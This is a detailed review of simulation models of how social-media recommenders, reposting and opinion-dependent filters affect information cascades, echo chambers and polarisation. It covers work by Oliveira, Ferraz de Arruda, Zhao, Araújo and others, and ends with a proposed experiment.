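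The filter depends only on the opinions of the poster and the follower, not on the post's own opinion. Suppose Finn reposts Ana's article, and his follower Gita has the same opinion as he does. At φ = 0 she is certain to receive it, although its opinion is 1.3 away from theirs. At φ = π/2 she has no chance of receiving it. She would also have no chance of receiving an article against the tram from him, although both of them would like it. A person with moderate opinions reaches the same followers whether they post an extreme item or a moderate one. The post's opinion affects delivery only by influencing who posts it.

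When rewiring is possible, the receiving filter can also change who follows whom. At φ = 0, complete opponents always see each other's posts, so a post may well repel one of them and end the link between them. At φ = π/2, they never see each other's posts, which protects the link under the 2021 rules because only a post that arrives can repel a follower. Oliveira and colleagues switched rewiring off for their cascade experiments, which removes this effect.

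### A smoother filter that does favour the like-minded

The 2021 paper tests two adjustable receiving filters. One is the filter above. The other halves the effect of the opinion gap:

P = cos²(π/4 · |bᵢ − bⱼ| + φ)

Only half a cycle of the curve now fits between complete agreement and complete opposition, so φ can tell them apart.

| φ in the smoother filter | Gap 0 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 1.5 | Gap 2 |
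|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| π/4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| π/2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |

In the smoother filter, the chance of delivery at φ = 0 falls steadily as disagreement grows, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about recommenders and echo chambers. At φ = π/2 it rises steadily, as it would on a platform that showed people what they most disagreed with. The same value of φ can have opposite effects in the two filters. At φ = 0, a user never receives a complete opponent's posts in the smoother filter but always receives them in the steeper one, so a result for φ = 0 is hard to interpret unless the filter is named.

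Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues describe φ = 0 in the steeper filter as serving both agreement and disagreement, and they suggest a platform might want this because both can keep users engaged. On this reading, φ = 0 roughly represents a recommender that has learned that users react to people they strongly agree or disagree with but scroll past everyone in between. That seems a fair description of one kind of engagement-driven feed, especially given the heavy weight Twitter gave to replies in 2023, but it is a poor description of a feed that simply shows people more of what they agree with.

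A researcher could test that simpler kind of feed without writing new software. Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno (2025) describe their Python library for these models in *Dynamical opinion clusters exploration suite*. The library includes both filters, as well as a constant one that delivers everything and one that applies the aligned-posting formula to delivery. This last filter's delivery probability is 1, 0.5 and 0 at gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1, and stays at 0 for larger gaps. Oliveira and colleagues used the steeper filter throughout, so their results do not show how either filter that favours agreement would affect cascades.

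### Measuring polarisation

To decide whether a simulation has ended in polarisation, Oliveira and colleagues use the bimodality coefficient, which measures whether the distribution of opinions looks like two peaks or one. For n users it is

BC = (s² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here s is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, and k is the excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of its tails with that of a bell curve. With a thousand users, the last term in the denominator is very close to 3. A bell curve has s = 0 and k = 0, so its coefficient is about 1/3. If half the users are at −1 and half at 1, k = −2 and the coefficient is about 1.

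The threshold of 5/9 is the value for a perfectly even spread, where k = −1.2. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) warn in *Good things peak in pairs* that skewness can make the coefficient misleading. They constructed a distribution of 100 values with one obvious peak and a long tail. Its coefficient wrongly indicated two peaks, and was higher than that of a similar distribution that did have two. They recommend checking the result against the dip test and looking at the distribution itself.

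The coefficient also does not reflect the relative sizes of the camps. If 990 users are at 1 and ten are at −1, the coefficient is still close to 1, although most people would call this near-consensus with a few dissenters. To account for unequal peaks, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added a second measure, balance, which divides the number of users on the smaller side of zero by the number on the larger. In this example, balance would be about 0.01.

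The coefficient also doesn't use information about links. de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno (2023) tried to fix this in *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* by combining each user's opinion with the average opinion of the accounts they follow before computing the coefficient. In a polarised network where people were linked to those who disagreed with them, the ordinary coefficient was 0.96 and the new one only 0.42. But in a polarised network with no clear division, the new coefficient was still 0.93, so it cannot reliably distinguish echo chambers from polarisation either.

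### What the model leaves out

The receiving filter makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each post and follower. Unlike posts in a ranked feed such as X's, these posts do not compete for a place near the top. The closest they come to competing is in the memory list, where a newer post always takes priority over an older one. Users also see every post that reaches them, a limitation that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues acknowledge.

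The filter also doesn't predict engagement. It uses the exact opinions of both users, which a real platform can only guess from behaviour. It doesn't learn from what a user has liked, answered or ignored. In the main experiments it is the same for everyone, so two users with the same opinion would be treated alike even if one enjoys arguing and the other mutes every opponent.

The model also delivers posts only along follow links, so its recommender can withhold a post from a follower but cannot show it to anyone else. As in the earlier branching example with blocked links, no new viewers replace the followers who miss the post, so cascades tend to shrink when the recommender withholds posts.

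Finally, all users are equally active. In a run of a million steps with 1,000 users, each user gets about 1,000 turns, and nearly all get between 900 and 1,100. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this oversimplifies the timing of activity on real platforms, where researchers often model extreme events as bursts. They suggest this is one reason their simulations reproduce the largest recorded cascades poorly. The simplification is awkward for a study of maximum cascade size, because a burst of activity or a few very busy users could change the largest cascade in a run.

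## Cascade size as recommendation control varies

Oliveira and colleagues designed their main experiment to make it hard for information to spread. They split 1,000 users into two communities of 500 and gave everyone in one community the opinion 1 and everyone in the other −1. Users follow eight accounts and have eight followers on average, which makes about 8,000 links. Only 1% of these, or about 80, join the two communities. Rewiring is off, so the links never change. The opinion step Δ is 0.1, and each memory list holds one item.

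The population is therefore fully polarised and its network almost completely divided before the recommender has any effect, so the experiment cannot show whether a recommender would have divided the network.

The researchers tested 41 evenly spaced values of φ from 0 to π, each with five values of the innovation probability μ, the lowest of which was 0. For each pair of values, they ran 500 simulations of a million steps each and averaged the size of each simulation's largest cascade. They did this for both conflicting and aligned posting, for a total of 205,000 simulations.

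### Cascades collapse around π/2

Under both posting filters, the maximum cascade size was lowest when φ was around π/2. Lower values of μ allowed larger cascades. The two filters gave curves of similar shape, although at μ = 0 the results varied slightly more between runs under conflicting posting. Oliveira and colleagues plot the sizes as curves but give no values in the text. A cascade could reach at most 1,000 users.

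μ has this effect because items compete for the single place in each memory list. When users create fewer new items, each existing item faces less competition and has more chances of being reposted.

The effect of φ comes from the starting opinions. When every user starts at −1 or 1, raising φ to π/2 reduces delivery equally on every link until it reaches zero, and raising φ further to π restores delivery to 100%.

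However, cascades don't necessarily shrink in proportion to delivery. If the filter lets through half as many posts, each post reaches half as many followers. But an item also stays in a follower's memory list about twice as long before another replaces it, so the follower gets about twice as many turns to repost it. The two effects roughly cancel for an item that people already hold.

They do not cancel out for a new item. Memory lists fill with items received from others, so the creator posts a new item only once. If the creator has eight followers, that post reaches all eight at φ = 0, but only 1.2 on average at φ = 3π/8.

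When φ is very close to π/2, the simulation also ends before posts can spread far. At the nearest tested values on either side, the initial chance of delivery is 0.6%. If users post on half their turns, each user receives about 25 items in a million steps, compared with about 4,000 at φ = 0. Cascade size should therefore fall most steeply close to π/2.

### At exactly π/2, nobody receives anything

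At φ = π/2 there are no deliveries, so nobody can repost anyone else's item. Every cascade consists of one user, and the two camps stay at −1 and 1 however long the model runs. Both results follow from the starting conditions, so no simulation is needed to find them.

The number of cascades that Oliveira and colleagues report provides a check on this. They ran a separate set of 100 simulations for each of three values of φ, with μ at 0.2, and users would have created about 20 million items at each value. Under aligned posting, a user at −1 or 1 posts a quarter of the items they create, so there should be about 5.0 million cascades if nobody's opinion changes. They report 5,090,826 at φ = π/2. The items already in users' memory lists at the start, up to 100,000 over the 100 runs, could explain some or all of the difference.

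The other two settings produced far more cascades, with 9,372,911 at φ = 0 and 8,901,320 at φ = 3π/8. These are 47% and 45% of the items created, close to the 50% that users with an opinion of 0 would post. Opinions evidently moved far towards the middle at these settings and hardly moved, if at all, at φ = π/2. The numbers seem to come from the runs with aligned posting, because conflicting posting would produce about 10 million cascades at any value of φ.

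When Oliveira and colleagues compared items by opinion, extreme items had larger cascades than moderate ones even at π/2. There should be no difference if every cascade has one sharer. The main text does not explain this discrepancy, but there are some plausible explanations.

The simulations might have used a rounded value of φ. At 1.57, for example, the chance of delivery is about six in ten million, enough for one or two deliveries in a whole run under aligned posting. The few resulting two-person cascades would mostly involve extreme items, because users at −1 and 1 post those most often.

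The graph might also show the number of posts instead of the number of users. DOCES, the group's Python library for these models, records both a "count" and a "cascade_size" for each item (Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, 2025). A user who never receives anything keeps the same item for the whole run and gets about 800 chances to repost it. They repost it nearly every time if it is extreme and on their side, and almost never if it is close to neutral. Counting posts would therefore give extreme items much higher counts than near-neutral ones, even though nobody received them. Running DOCES at π/2 and comparing the two fields would probably show which number the graph uses.

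### Which opinions travel

At φ = 0, extreme items instead had the smaller cascades under both posting filters. At φ = 3π/8, conflicting posting noticeably limited the spread of moderate items. Aligned posting limited it less, and items from the whole range of opinions could still spread.

The receiving filter does not depend on an item's opinion, so φ can only affect these rankings indirectly, by changing users' opinions and so what they post. Under conflicting posting, a user at −1 or 1 never posts a neutral item, posts half of those at −0.5 or 0.5, and always posts those at either extreme. Extreme items therefore have an advantage while users' opinions stay at the extremes, but if users move towards the middle, moderate items have the advantage instead.

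The poor performance of extreme items at φ = 0 thus suggests that many users had left the extremes, even under conflicting posting. They may still have formed two camps that were closer together. At φ = 3π/8, where far fewer posts got through at first, users who posted in the conflicting way probably stayed closer to their starting positions.

The way Oliveira and colleagues measured cascade size exaggerates some of the differences. They sorted items into 1,000 narrow ranges of opinion and took the largest cascade in each, but people do not post equally often in every range. With aligned posting and everyone still at −1 or 1, the range next to 1 would contain about 10,000 cascades, and a range near 0.1 only about 250. The largest of 10,000 will usually be bigger than the largest of 250, even if a typical item spreads equally far in both ranges.

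### When the two camps dissolve

The third set of simulations measured polarisation after a million steps, with 1,000 runs for each combination of 41 values of μ from 0.1 to 0.9 and the same three values of φ. At φ = π/2, the bimodality coefficient stayed well above 5/9 for every μ and both posting filters, as it must if nobody receives anything.

Under aligned posting at φ = 0 and 3π/8, however, the coefficient varied widely from run to run when μ was low. From about μ = 0.3, the runs narrowed to a single peak, and the coefficient stayed below 5/9 for most of the remaining range. Oliveira and colleagues report that under conflicting posting, by contrast, moderate items fail to grow and more new content does not dissolve the camps in the same way.

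The model's rules explain most of the contrast. Under aligned posting, if a user and all their neighbours are at 1, the neighbours create and post only items between 0 and 1. No item can be more extreme than 1, so almost every post draws the user inwards, by 0.085 on average. If the whole community moves to 0.5, its members post items as low as −0.5 but none above 1, and the average pull is still inwards, but only 0.004 per post. At 0 there is no average pull. With enough new items and enough time, both communities should drift to the middle without hearing from each other.

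Conflicting posting removes this drift. When a reader with opinion b receives a new item from someone with opinion a, the average change in the reader's opinion, leaving aside the limits at −1 and 1, is

(Δ/π) · sin(π(a − b))

This is zero when the reader and poster agree, because the extreme opposing items that the poster shares repel the reader exactly as much as the agreeable ones attract. The reader moves towards the poster if their opinions are less than 1 apart, and away if they are more than 1 apart. Each camp therefore holds together, and items shared between camps tend to push them further apart.

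These averages apply to new items. Reposts complicate them because what gets reposted depends on which items are already circulating. That is probably why the results vary so much when μ is low. When a community hears the same few items repeatedly, where it ends up depends on which items those happen to be.

Posting filters can affect whether opinion splits even without a selective recommender. In their 2021 paper, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested the filters on a random network in which everyone received every post and no links changed. Conflicting posting produced two peaks in the distribution of opinions, and aligned posting produced one. In the experiment with two communities, the contrast between the filters also seems to come from the filters themselves, and φ matters largely because it determines whether posts arrive at all.

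In the runs where opinions lost their polarisation, the networks are just as divided as before, with about 80 links between the communities. A low coefficient also does not necessarily mean that opinions became moderate, because the single peak can lie near an extreme. In some of the 2021 simulations without rewiring, one camp grew at the other's expense until nearly everyone was close to the same extreme.

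### Does φ ever favour the like-minded?

The collapse around π/2 shows that blocking nearly all posts limits the spread of information. It is not evidence that recommending like-minded posts does, because φ initially has the same effect on allies and opponents.

Once opinions move, the filter begins to distinguish between allies and opponents, but which group it favours depends on whether the setting is below or above π/2. The table compares 3π/8 with 5π/8, which are equally far from π/2 and start with the same chance of delivery.

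| Two users | Opinion gap | Delivery at φ = 3π/8 | Delivery at φ = 5π/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same camp, no movement | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same camp, slightly apart | 0.1 | 5% | 27% |
| Same camp, further apart | 0.2 | 0.6% | 42% |
| Opposed camps, no movement | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Opposed camps, slightly closer | 1.9 | 27% | 5% |
| Opposed camps, closer still | 1.8 | 42% | 0.6% |

At 3π/8, two allies whose opinions drift 0.2 apart almost stop hearing from each other, while opponents whose opinions move 0.2 closer hear from each other nearly three times as often. The reverse happens at 5π/8. So for small initial changes of opinion, settings below π/2 favour contact between opponents, and settings above it favour contact between allies. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2021, that a setting of 3π/4 could favour agreement.

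The simulations of cascade size contain a partial test of like-minded recommendation. The settings 3π/8 and 5π/8 start with the same amount of post delivery, so any difference between their largest cascades must come from which links deliver the posts. Oliveira and colleagues discuss the fall around π/2 as a whole and do not compare the two sides. Their simulations of content and final opinions used only 0, 3π/8 and π/2, which leaves out the half of the range that favours like-minded recommendation.

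The lasting polarisation near π/2 also depends on where opinions start. de Arruda and colleagues used the same receiving filter with conflicting posting in a random network. Opinions began evenly spread, and users could rewire. Setting φ to 1.473, just below π/2, led to consensus, while φ = 0.785 led to polarisation. With evenly spread opinions, many pairs of users are about 1 apart, and a setting near π/2 delivers nearly all the posts between them.

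### Why the largest cascade cannot reveal crossing

As in the tram example, a cascade's size does not necessarily show whether it crossed between groups. Neither community here has more than 500 members, so only a cascade larger than that must have crossed.

The curves of maximum cascade size have similar shapes under the two posting filters, so this measure can miss large differences in how easily items spread between groups. Aligned posting makes cross-group spread impossible at the start, even at φ = 0 where every post arrives, because a user at 1 posts only items above 0 and a user at −1 never posts those. Under conflicting posting, users at −1 and 1 are equally likely to post any given item, so an item that crosses one of the 80 links is as likely to be shared in the new group as in its original one.

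This contrast weakens as the simulation goes on, because aligned users who move towards the middle start to share items from just across the divide. With aligned posting, φ = 0 and μ above 0.3, the camps have usually dissolved by the end. Since the largest cascade can occur at any time in a million steps, it may have spread through a population that was no longer polarised. Any difference between it and a cascade at φ = π/2 may then reflect users' opinions as well as how items were delivered.

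For each item, the cascade statistics described in the 2025 DOCES paper include its opinion, its size, when it appeared and disappeared, and a "user_opinion", which may be the opinion of the person who first posted it. They do not include the communities of the people who shared it, so the software would not have supplied this missing information automatically.

### What Oliveira and colleagues conclude

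Oliveira and colleagues claim less than common worries about recommenders suggest. They write, accurately, that settings around π/2 hinder communication "within and between communities", and they call the result an information-limiting environment. They ask when polarisation persists in such an environment and when it fades.

The experiment helps to answer this by showing that changing what people are willing to post can determine whether the camps survive, even with the same links, starting opinions and value of φ. It also shows that camps can dissolve when nobody changes whom they follow, which was not obvious from simulations where rewiring and opinion change happen together.

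The paper's suggestion that platforms might reduce polarisation by increasing the diversity of content is less well supported. It fits the runs with aligned posting in which posts reached other users. At π/2, extra diversity has no effect because nobody sees it. The model also draws the opinion of each new item at random, so raising μ automatically supplies moderate content, even to users at the extremes. Real partisans who wrote more posts would probably write mostly partisan ones, so the pull towards the middle would be weaker.

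In the 2024 preprint of the study, Oliveira and colleagues leave bias in recommendation to future work and propose studying how users who connect the two communities affect the flow of information between them.

### A simulation that would test the claim

The smoother receiving filter from the 2021 paper is a better starting point because it favours like-minded users at φ = 0. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it that year on a network with two well-separated communities and no rewiring, but they set φ to 1.47, where it strongly favours opponents, and the model did not yet allow reposts. Of 50 runs, 46% ended in echo chambers, and the others could end in consensus.

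Simply repeating the main experiment with the smoother filter would be misleading, because 99% of links in that network join allies. Moving φ from 0 to π/2 would cut initial delivery from 99% of links to 1%, and cascades would collapse again. Like-minded recommendation would appear to enlarge cascades only because it left more links open.

A fair test has to change who receives posts without changing how many people do. One way is to compare two networks of 1,000 users, with half at −1 and half at 1:

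- In the first, users have eight followers on average, half of them opponents. The smoother filter at φ = 0 blocks the opponents, so each post reaches four allies on average.
- In the second, users have four followers on average, half of them opponents, and every post arrives. Each post reaches two allies and two opponents on average.

Conflicting posting would make both sides equally willing to share. Setting Δ to 0 would keep opinions fixed, so the camps could not dissolve partway through. The researchers would record each sharer's community and report the size of each cascade and how many of its sharers were outside the community where it began.

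In the first network, nothing crosses between the communities, so no cascade can exceed 500 people. In the second, the limit is 1,000, and the theory of simple contagion suggests that about half the sharers in a sizeable cascade should be outside the community where it started. When μ is high, even the largest cascades involve a few dozen people, so the two networks should produce cascades of nearly the same size. When μ is close to 0, a single item can spread to everyone it can reach, so the largest cascade in the first network should be about half as large as in the second. A complete barrier between the communities could therefore have almost no visible effect on cascade size over much of the range of μ.

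The next step would be to restore Δ to 0.1 and see whether the barrier lasts. The smoother filter starts to let posts across as soon as opponents are less than 2 apart, but the chance is only 0.6% at a gap of 1.9. With aligned posting, each community might drift towards the middle on its own until the filter let posts pass between them, whereas under conflicting posting the few posts that got across would tend to push the communities apart again.

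DOCES already provides most of the tools for this, including the smoother filter. According to the *DOCES* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, version 0.1.0 also lets researchers supply their own receiving filter, as long as delivery depends only on the gap between the two users' opinions. Counting crossings would take a small change to the program so that it stores who shared each item as well as how many people did.

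## Simulations of how recommendation divides a network

Oliveira and colleagues' main experiment began with an already divided population. Other simulations, most with a random start, let links change to test whether a recommender divides the population. Their results conflict, in large part because the modellers make different assumptions about how people react to a post they strongly disagree with.

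### When everyone receives every post

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran their 2021 model on random networks of about 1,000 users with an average of eight links each. Opinions were evenly spread at the start. Besides conflicting and aligned posting, the researchers tried indiscriminate posting, in which users post whatever they come across.

When users could rewire their connections by unfollowing opponents, a receiving filter that delivered every post never split opinions into two camps. Opinions gathered around a single peak under conflicting and aligned posting, and stayed evenly spread under indiscriminate posting. Without rewiring, the same filter produced two camps under conflicting posting, so in this model, letting people unfollow their opponents prevented polarisation in that case.

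The simulation's rules may explain this surprising result. Under conflicting posting, opponents repel each other, and when links are fixed they keep pushing each other towards the extremes. When users can unfollow the people who repel them, they end up following mostly people who attract them, so repulsion no longer keeps the camps apart.

### Echo chambers with almost no echo

With rewiring on, clear echo chambers appeared only when users posted indiscriminately and φ was close to 1.5. This held for both the steeper and the smoother receiving filter.

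Close to π/2, both filters hide nearly all posts between users who agree, so the posts they deliver are mainly between users who disagree.

Contact with opponents therefore seems to have divided these networks. A post expressing a distant opinion may repel the reader, who may then cut the link to the person who sent it. Links between allies survive because allies hardly ever receive each other's posts, and the rules don't let people cut links to those with similar opinions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues identified echo chambers by comparing each user's opinion with the average opinion of the users they were linked to, whether or not those users' posts reached them. Members of these groups are linked but hear almost nothing from each other, so the groups only partly fit the definition of an echo chamber used here.

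The lack of posts may also explain why opinions polarise. When posts express random opinions, their pushes and pulls on a reader cancel out on average, whatever the reader's own opinion. The reader's opinion then changes at random, one step for each post received. Users accumulate at the opinions where they receive the fewest posts, because their opinions seldom change there.

The simulations without rewiring allow a check on this explanation. If opinions are evenly spread and the steeper filter is in use, a user at either extreme receives half of the posts sent to them, whatever φ is. A user at 0 receives a fraction

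½ − sin(2φ)/π

This is less than half when φ is below π/2, so opinions should gather in the middle. It is more than half when φ is between π/2 and π, so opinions should gather at the extremes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found this pattern, with one peak in the distribution of opinions when φ is below π/2 and two when it is above. For the smoother filter, the same reasoning predicts a single peak when φ is between π/4 and 3π/4, and they found this too.

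In this model, a recommender can polarise opinions just by leaving alone the people at the extremes. But the argument assumes that users post things whether or not they agree with them, which few political partisans do. This mechanism is also very different from the usual explanation, in which people become more extreme because they hear too much from their own side.

### Reposts and boosted users

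The amount of reposting can determine whether a network divides, even if the recommender stays the same. Oliveira and colleagues tested this on a random network of 1,000 users who each followed about ten others. They used conflicting posting, enabled rewiring and set φ to π/2. When every post was new (μ = 1), opinions had settled around 0 after 100,000 steps, and the network still looked random. With μ at 0.1, so that most posts were reposts, the network separated into two densely connected groups with largely opposed opinions.

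Repeated items can keep pushing readers in one direction, whereas the effects of new ones tend to average out. In a separate set of 100 runs with no new items, opinions ended up concentrated on a few values. However, as in the 2021 simulations, φ was set to hide posts from people who agree, so the result may not apply to a recommender that favours such posts.

Platforms can also favour particular users. After Twitter began to sell verification along with greater visibility, de Arruda and colleagues added to the model "priority users", whose posts skip the receiving filter and reach all their followers. At φ = 0.785, where the model normally produces echo chambers, increasing the number of priority users reduced the division, and did so faster if those users posted only content close to their own opinion.

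The steeper filter's shape at this setting helps explain the result. It blocks every post between users half a point apart, who would attract each other most strongly under conflicting posting, and delivers every post between users 1.5 points apart, who would repel each other most strongly. Priority users thus bypass a filter that favours repulsion. The same boost might not help with a different filter.

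The boost also stopped helping when the boosted users were committed extremists. de Arruda and colleagues gave half of these users a fixed opinion of −1 and the other half a fixed opinion of 1. Echo chambers grew stronger as the number of extremists rose, and were stronger with the boost than without it. Even where the population would otherwise have reached consensus, a minority of boosted extremists could split it into two camps. Selling visibility might therefore be harmless if buyers resembled other users, but it would be risky if the most committed people were the most eager to buy it.

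### Segregation before polarisation

In bounded-confidence models, people move towards opinions within a fixed distance of their own and ignore the rest. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) added recommenders to such a model in *Segregation Before Polarization*. The model has 500 users, who each follow about 15 others and hold opinions between −1 and 1. At each step, users see ten recommended posts and the latest posts from the accounts they follow.

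Users move towards the average of the posts that lie within 0.45 of their own opinion. Suppose someone at 0.2 sees posts at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4. The first two are close enough to count, and their average is 0.3. With an influence strength of 0.05, the user moves a twentieth of the way there, to 0.205. The post at −0.4 has no effect on their opinion, but they may unfollow whoever posted it and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with. The user then either posts their own opinion or reposts something they agree with.

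Zhao and colleagues compared an opinion-based recommender, which picks the posts closest to the user's opinion, with a structure-based one, which picks recent posts by people who share the most neighbours with the user. They simulated 1,024 combinations of settings, 36 times each, and measured segregation and polarisation. Segregation is the share of follow links that join people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other, rescaled so that a random network scores zero. Polarisation depends on the distances between all pairs of opinions, whether or not the two people are linked.

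Whether opinions split or the network segregates first depends mainly on whether people change their opinions or their links faster. In an example with random recommendations and a 2.5% chance of rewiring at each step, opinions split first when influence strength was 0.05, but the network segregated first when it was 0.005.

The recommender made a difference when opinions and links changed at similar speeds, and the opinion-based one tended to make segregation come before polarisation. Users can rewire only if they are recommended a post they agree with, and a recommender that searches for the closest opinions nearly always supplies one. But in some populations where opinions changed much faster than links, the same recommender made polarisation come first.

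A network can be fully segregated in this sense and still be connected. For example, people at −0.8 might follow people at −0.4, who follow people at 0, and so on up to 0.8. Every link joins people within 0.45 of each other, so segregation is complete, but a chain of links still connects the extremes. Influence can travel along this chain and slowly draw everyone together. This is probably why populations that segregated first almost always ended in consensus when nobody reposted.

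When people did repost, a substantial proportion of those populations ended up polarised. A repost carries an opinion to people who don't follow its author, which should help connect the network, but it can also bring people opinions they reject from someone they otherwise agree with. If a user reposts something 0.4 away from their own opinion, it may be 0.8 away from that of a follower who is 0.4 away on the other side. The follower may then stop following the user, which removes the link that carried the repost. In the populations that segregated first, reposting raised the number of such departures by 34% and made them happen later.

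Zhao and colleagues also found that reposting reduced the average change in opinion in these populations but made it much more variable. They think this is because clusters of users become stuck before they can merge. Lowering μ in Oliveira and colleagues' model had a similar effect on the final outcome, even though readers in that model can be repelled. The similar results make it more plausible that recirculating old content can divide a network.

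The evidence about recommenders is weaker. Zhao and colleagues set the confidence distance at 0.45 because populations tended to form two camps at around 0.4, even with random recommendations. A population so close to that boundary may be unusually sensitive to small changes in the rules. The main comparison also leaves out random recommendation, so it shows how the opinion-based and structure-based recommenders differ, but not how much division either one adds.

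### Recommending people to follow

Many platforms also recommend accounts to follow, which changes the network more directly than recommending posts. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) modelled account recommendations in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. At each step, every user accepts one recommended link and drops an existing one at random. Neighbours pull a user's opinion towards their own however much they disagree, and the population reaches consensus if new links are random, so any lasting polarisation in the model must come from the recommendations.

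The recommender combines similarity of opinion with the number of shared neighbours. The researchers can change the weight on each, as well as an exponent that sets how strongly similarity counts. Ignoring a small noise term, someone four times closer in opinion is four times as likely to be recommended on the basis of opinion when the exponent is 1, and 64 times as likely when it is 3.

Both forms of similarity polarised the population once they were weighted strongly enough. Opinion similarity did so at an exponent of about 1, usually splitting the network into two unconnected groups of roughly equal size. Shared neighbours had to be weighted more strongly, and they split the network into a large majority and many small groups of dissenters. Opinions varied less in this second outcome, so measuring opinions alone would have missed that the network was more fragmented.

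Dantas Franco and colleagues suggest using shared neighbours to offset the effect of opinion similarity. When that effect was strong, giving some weight to shared neighbours kept the network connected, with fairly moderate opinions on both sides. Extremism was lowest when the exponent for shared neighbours was below 0.4. At 0.4, ten shared neighbours count only about 2.5 times as much as one, and at 0 the structural part of the recommendation is random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recommending near-random strangers. Platforms would find this less attractive, because people are less likely to accept such recommendations than the model assumes.

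The effect of a recommender also depends on how divided the network already is. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, generated networks of 400 users and about 5,500 links. They varied how separate the communities were and how many members shared their community's opinion, then compared simulations with and without a recommender. Some recommenders used only links, including one based on the method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow", and another matched people by opinion.

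All of them strengthened echo chambers when most people agreed with their community and many links still joined different communities. The effect was negligible when the communities were already like-minded and nearly separate. One measure was the correlation between a user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts they follow. With a random-walk recommender and bounded-confidence users, this correlation rose by 0.08 in the more mixed network and did not change in the divided one.

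This does not rule out harm from recommendation once echo chambers exist. The correlation has little room to rise when people already agree with nearly everyone they follow. Links also never change in the simulations without a recommender, so the existing division persists there too. On a real platform, people might make new contacts across the divide without a recommender, and adding one could prevent this without deepening the division.

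Cinus and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed how users choose whom to unfollow. Normally, a user who accepts a recommendation drops another account at random. When users were more likely to drop accounts they disagreed with, the increase rose from 0.08 to 0.76. Even in mixed networks where few people shared their community's opinion, the change in the correlation went from −0.03 to 0.64. The recommender still supplies the new links, but most of the sorting comes from users' decisions about which old ones to drop.

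### Why repulsion can reverse the result

In the models of Zhao, Dantas Franco and Cinus and their colleagues, opponents may influence or ignore each other, but they do not push each other away. Adding this repulsion to a model can reverse the effect of like-minded recommendation.

Suppose a user with an opinion of 0.6 has a feed split equally between allies, also at 0.6, and opponents at −0.6. If users move a tenth of the way towards the average opinion in their feed, this user moves 0.06 towards the opponents. If users ignore opinions that far from their own, the user doesn't move. If opponents repel the user 40% as strongly as they would have attracted them, the user moves 0.024 further away. A recommender that cuts the opponents' share of the feed from 50% to 1% makes either movement 50 times smaller. It therefore prevents reconciliation if opponents attract each other, and slows the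 split if they repel each other.

Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model of Opinion*, tested this in a fuller simulation of 200 users who divide their attention between people physically near them and a feed with ten places. Users move towards opinions within 0.3 of their own and, in the first version of the model, ignore all others. In this version, links made without regard to opinion merged many of the small groups that had formed among physical neighbours, reducing their number from about seven to between three and four. A platform that favoured similar opinions kept people in echo chambers.

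Araújo then made users move away from opinions at least 0.9 from their own, and the ranking of the platforms reversed. A simple equation accounts for most of the result. If there are two equal camps at −y and y, their distance from the centre grows at the rate

dy/dt = 2 · a · r · p · y

Here a is the share of attention that users give to the platform, r is the strength of repulsion and p is the fraction of the feed that comes from the opposing camp. The 2 appears because the camps are 2y apart. The platform's design affects only p.

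The table uses Araújo's main settings, a = 0.6 and r = 0.4. The predicted times come from the equation, and the variances come from the full simulation, where the highest possible variance is 1.

| What the platform favours | Opponents' share of the feed with camps at ±0.6 | Predicted time to go from ±0.6 to ±1 | Variance of opinions at time 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 50% | 2 | 0.98 |
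| Posts about 0.8 away from the user | 99.8% | 800 | 0.89 |
| Similar opinions | 0.8% | 850 | 0.66 |

The platform that favours disagreement separates the camps fastest at first. The separation slows near the extremes because opponents' opinions are then almost 2 apart, much further than the distance the platform is set to favour. The platform that favours similar opinions separates the camps slowly from the start because opponents seldom meet. This delays extreme polarisation, but the camps still move towards the extremes because users see a few opposing posts.

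In these simulations, polarised opinions and a divided network also did not always occur together. On the neutral platform, opinions became as polarised as they could be while people's feeds remained completely mixed. On the platform that favoured similar opinions, people saw almost nobody from the other camp, yet their opinions were the least polarised. If real people react as the simulated ones did, breaking up echo chambers could make opinions more extreme.

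Araújo calls the evidence that people repel each other mixed, because some studies that follow networks over time support it while controlled laboratory experiments find little of it. The result also depends on how far apart people must be before they repel each other. In the simulation, camps form at around ±0.6, or 1.2 apart, before repulsion takes over. When Araújo raised the threshold for repulsion to 1.3, the difference between the two selective platforms was no larger than the variation between runs.

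### Agents that read and write

A modeller can use a large language model to determine how each user reacts, instead of choosing a rule for opinion change. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, with 100 simulated users who discussed remote work. An active user wrote a post, and the language model then updated each recipient's opinion based on the post and the recipient's current stance and stubbornness. Users had no memory of earlier posts and could not repost.

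The researchers recommended either new links, added before the discussion began, or individual posts, each shown to four extra people. They chose the recipients by shared neighbours or by a method that also used opinions. After 200 steps, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 without recommendation and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher in all four conditions with recommendation.

However, recommendation also gave people more to read. The original network had about 250 links, and the researchers added 200 more. To control for this, they stopped each simulation with recommendation once it had delivered as many posts as the one without, which took an average of 113 steps. Variance was then between 0.68 and 0.72, compared with 0.64 without recommendation, so the largest increase fell from 0.12 to 0.08.

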